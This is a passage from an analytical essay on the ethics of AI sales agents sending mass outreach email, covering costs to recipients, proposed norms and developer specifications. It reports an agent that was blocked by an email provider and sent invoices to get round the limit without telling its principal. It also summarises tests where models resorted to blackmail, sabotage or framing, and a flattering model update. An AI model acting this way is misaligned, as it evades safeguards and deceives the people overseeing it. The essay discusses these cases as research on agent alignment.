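### Twenty meetings from 5,000 addresses

Suppose a firm tells its agent to book 20 sales meetings and gives it 5,000 addresses scraped from the web. At Belkins's average reply rate of 0.45%, writing to all of them would get about 22 replies. If each recipient spends five seconds on the message, it would also take about seven hours of strangers' time, worth roughly $174 at the wage Rao and Reiley use. This estimate excludes any harm to later senders.

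Twenty-two replies are unlikely to produce 20 meetings. Some people will write back only to refuse, and if half the replies lead to a meeting, the agent books 11. It could book some more by following up, but two more emails to everyone who didn't reply would take nearly 14 more hours of strangers' time.

The average also hides large differences between recipients. The table shows one way a list like this might divide, with invented reply rates that give about the same total.

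| Recipients | Number | Reply rate | Replies | Strangers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best matches | 200 | 4.5% | 9 | 17 minutes |
| Possible customers | 800 | 0.9% | 7 | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| Everyone else | 4,000 | 0.16% | 6 | 5 hours 33 minutes |

If a reply is worth $50, as in the earlier example, an email to somebody in the last group earns the firm 8 cents on average. That exceeds the 3.5 cents of time the reader loses, so counting only those two amounts would justify sending it. Adding the 20 cents of damage to trust raises the harm to 23.5 cents, which is more than the firm gains. Emails to the 800 possible customers earn 45 cents each, which exceeds the harm even with the damage to trust included. The right number to contact could therefore be 1,000, but that depends on the damage to trust, which nobody has measured.

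The agent can still start with the 200 best matches, who would bring 9 of the 22 replies and take up only 4% of the strangers' time. Their answers would also show whether the guesses about reply rates were accurate. The agent should then tell its principal that it expects four or five meetings from this group, and explain why it stopped there. It could add that the next 800 people might bring three or four more meetings, and that referrals or a later deadline would be better ways to reach 20.

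Even the full mailing would probably have missed the target, so the agent should give its principal this report whichever plan it follows. The principal may also know something that changes the plan. For instance, if the other 4,000 people visited the firm's stand at a trade fair, they are much more likely to be interested than the agent assumed.

### Six norms and what a principal may fairly ask

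The case suggests several norms for agents that sell things or look for work:

- **Fabrication:** the agent never reviews an experience nobody had, and never poses as a customer, person or firm that doesn't exist.
- **Disclosure:** in its first message to a stranger, the agent states that it is an AI and whom it acts for.
- **Plausible interest:** the agent writes to a stranger only if it can name a fact about that person that makes them likelier than most to want the message.
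- **Refusals:** when somebody tells one agent to stop, every agent run by the same operator stops.
- **Complaints:** the agent subtracts complaints from its results in the same calculation that adds replies.
- **Unreachable targets:** if the agent can't honestly meet its target, it reports this as soon as it can tell, with the number it does expect.

The norm against fabrication doesn't prevent an agent from doing anything its principal could fairly ask for. The firm can still ask its buyers for honest reviews. Invented identities have a few legitimate uses, such as a phishing test that a company orders for its own staff, but in that case the company has agreed to the deception.

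Disclosure reduces replies, since 61% of the workers in Firmable's survey distrusted pitches written by AI. A principal can fairly ask the agent to keep the disclosure to one line, and has a good case for omitting the disclosure when an employee chooses the recipient, checks the draft and signs it. But the principal can't fairly ask the agent to seek replies that depend on the recipient mistaking software for a person. Firms that disclose will lose some business to firms that don't, which gives them a reason to support a rule requiring every firm to disclose.

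Plausible interest is the hardest of the six to apply. A firm with a new product doesn't yet know who will want it, so it can fairly ask for small trials. But a language model can produce a reason to write to anyone. "You run a business, and our software helps businesses" is true of everyone on the list. Requiring a fact that sets the recipient apart from the rest of the list helps, but only if the agent compares reply rates and drops the reason when the people it singled out reply no more often than others.

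The operator's agents can share refusals with little more than one list that they all check. The principal may still send an invoice or a safety recall to someone who has refused its advertising. A platform such as iLands runs agents for many principals, and a person who dislikes one agent's offer may welcome another's. Recipients there need one option to refuse a single agent and another to refuse all of them.

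If 0.08% of recipients complain, there is one complaint for every 1,250 emails, and those emails took almost $44 worth of readers' time. An agent could deduct that amount for each complaint, just as it adds $50 for each reply. A principal can fairly dispute the amount, but setting it at zero would ignore the harm, as the original metric did. The agent should also count people who write back asking it to stop, since otherwise it could improve its score by making it harder to complain.

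A principal can fairly ask an agent to try other honest methods before reporting a problem with its target, because an agent that gives up after ten emails is of little use. But the principal can't fairly ask not to be told at all. The Qwen agent in Bottleneck Labs' test should have reported back when its second email provider blocked it, but it sent 50 invoices instead.

The six norms shouldn't all be equally binding. An agent should refuse to invent a customer no matter who asks. If the principal wants to send 4,000 lawful but poorly aimed emails, it seems enough for the agent to object, explain why and leave the decision to the principal, who is responsible for the campaign. If the agent decides not to send some of the emails, it must say so, because sending 1,000 and reporting 5,000 would be another low-trust tactic.

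### What developers write down

Two of the companies that supply agents' models publish texts on how those models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) ranks broad ethics above helpfulness where the two conflict. It compares Claude to a highly ethical professional, who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties on a client's behalf. When Claude weighs a possible harm, it should consider how many people the harm affects, how severe and reversible it is, and whether those people consented.

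The constitution also notes that copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers set during training), so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake adds up across all of them. It recommends universalization as one helpful ideal, which includes asking what policy one would want a wider class of agents to follow. These passages apply well to mass email, but they leave the model to judge how much five seconds of a stranger's time should count.

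An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was more concrete. It listed sending emails among an action's side effects and told the model to favour approaches that cause little disruption, including to people who aren't its users. Neither users nor developers could override this root-level rule. If the model couldn't complete a task within the limits it had agreed with the user, it had to say so and ask for approval, much like the sixth norm above.

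One example in the 2025 text resembles the scraped list. A user who wants to propose a partnership asks for the email addresses, home addresses and credit-card details of everyone at a company. The unacceptable answer includes a plan to collect names from LinkedIn, guess people's email addresses and see which messages bounce. In another example, the model may list local estate agents with their contact details, because the agents advertise for business.

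OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Under the new version, minimising harm includes considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should also consider the circumstances of the people it affects and follow relevant social and professional norms. An agent doing mass outreach should therefore give some weight to how its messages affect the strangers who receive them.

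However, the rule about side effects now has less authority. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI moved it from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. The change may matter little in practice, because users could already authorise many side effects. The same revision tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that took this seriously would hesitate to use Stripe's invoices to get past an email limit.

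The two texts might lead to different results if a principal insisted on all 5,000 emails. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. Its model would therefore probably send the emails if they were lawful. Anthropic's text gives Claude more room to weigh the recipients' interests, so its answer is harder to predict. A lawful mailing that wastes a little of many people's time is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's text have obvious answers and don't teach the model how to handle difficult ones.

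### Whether restraint would make agents paternalistic

An agent that weighs harms to outsiders could start to manage other people's lives, for example by refusing a small firm's reasonable campaign because it has its own view of what society needs. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* rejects that role. The company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models obeyed only instructions that OpenAI thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions for everyone.

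The October revision adds a warning against acting on what a person would supposedly want after more thought. Mowshowitz quotes its example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. The model can mention the possible regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made.

This is a good reason for an agent to explain its concerns openly instead of quietly changing the plan, but a weaker reason to ignore third parties. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, but here the agent would be protecting other people, the recipients of a mass mailing they never agreed to. The six norms also limit only the agent's own actions. They don't require it to report its principal, sabotage a campaign or stop the firm from sending the emails some other way.

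An agent that contacts only people who might plausibly be interested could be paternalistic by deciding that nobody would want to hear about an unfamiliar product. Too strict a standard would hurt unknown firms most, because recipients have shown no earlier interest in them. Messaging a few people first reduces that risk, since they can decide for themselves whether they are interested.

### Rivals who keep sending

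A principal could also object that restraint would lose it business to less scrupulous competitors. One reply is that if a few developers supply the models behind most agents, as seems likely, a norm in one model governs thousands of senders at once. One firm's restraint may change nothing, but a developer's rule for all its agents would have an effect.

In the congestion model with 99 senders and a cost of 0.02 per message, each sender who follows the norm sends only about 5 messages, its share of the total that would earn the senders the most as a group. Each of the others sends the number that earns it the most, given what everyone else sends.

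| Senders who hold back | Total messages |
|---|---|
| 0 of 99 | 970 |
| 60 of 99 | 963 |
| 90 of 99 | 927 |
| 98 of 99 | 733 |
| 99 of 99 | 490 |

When 60 senders hold back, the other 39 send enough extra to replace nearly all of the lost volume. The restrained senders each lose about 12% of their original profit, while the others triple theirs. A developer with 60% of the market would therefore reduce the total volume by less than 1%, and some of its customers would have a strong reason to switch to a model without the norm.

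The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes the remaining senders can expand without limit, when many firms have few possible customers or too few staff to hold more meetings. Still, voluntary restraint looks like a poor substitute for limits that a mailbox provider or platform enforces on everyone.

The objection is much weaker for deception. A fake review misleads buyers about one product, and when one seller stops posting them, that doesn't automatically make room for others to post more. A norm against fabrication therefore does some good even if only a third of agents follow it. Even if honest sellers lose sales to cheats, they aren't entitled to mislead buyers too.

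A third difficulty is that one agent can't see how many others are writing to the same person. Shared records would solve this where they exist. Without them, an agent could account for its copies by writing only with some probability. Suppose 700 agents each identify Sebo as the best person to contact, and he would welcome two emails a week. If each agent writes to him that week with a probability of 2 in 700, he gets two emails on average. He has about a 14% chance of getting none and less than a 2% chance of getting more than five.

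Each agent would need to know roughly how many agents there were, but not what the others had decided. If they all guessed 70, Sebo would get 20 emails instead of two. A developer or platform is in a better position to estimate the number, and could build the adjustment into its agents.

### Whether norms hold under pressure

A written norm helps only if the model follows it when the reward favors breaking it. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how closely models follow their developers' specifications and describes significant gaps. OpenAI's specification discouraged flattery, but an April 2025 update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. Rewarding an agent for replies could similarly weaken a norm against pestering strangers.

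Principals sometimes add pressure without asking for anything improper. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people instructed machines to do tasks that rewarded cheating. They sought more cheating when they could set a broad goal or choose training examples than when they had to tell the machine exactly what to do. Business metrics allow the same vagueness. A manager who would hesitate to order 5,000 careless emails may find it easier to ask for 20 meetings.

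This strengthens the case for an agent telling its manager when a target can't be reached. If the agent asks whether to write to 4,000 unlikely prospects, the manager has to decide openly. Some will say yes, but others may not want to put that instruction in writing.

Köbis and colleagues also found that language models given instructions in ordinary language were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical ones. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Some of El and Zou's models became more misleading with training even when they were instructed to be truthful. A firm should therefore tell its sales agent explicitly not to invent customers, quotes or past purchases, and should still check what the agent sends.

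Better training might make norms more reliable than instructions alone. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, by giving it a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. After training on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations, it still misbehaved in 15%.

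The researchers then changed the training examples so that the assistant more often explained the values behind its choice. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text. In another experiment, the examples showed Claude advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma. This worked equally well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, although the test put the model itself in the dilemma.

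The quality of the advice made a large difference. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of cases, almost as often as without any training.

Training on examples that closely resembled the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits of other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The model trained on ethical advice did best on the audits. This suggests that the developer of a sales agent should teach it why strangers' time matters, as well as giving it examples of emails it shouldn't send.

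None of these tests involved spam. Blackmail has an obvious victim, while a mass mailing takes a few seconds from each of thousands of people and is often legal. A model could learn to refuse blackmail without learning what is wrong with mass mailing.

Developers could test the spam case by giving an agent a monthly meeting target and a long list of addresses, letting it fall behind, and counting how many unlikely prospects it contacts as the deadline approaches. Running the same test on the model with and without training on the reasons for restraint would show how much that training helps. The test should last long enough for the agent to exhaust the honest options, because the agents in Bottleneck Labs' tests tried ordinary marketing before they turned to spam and invoices.
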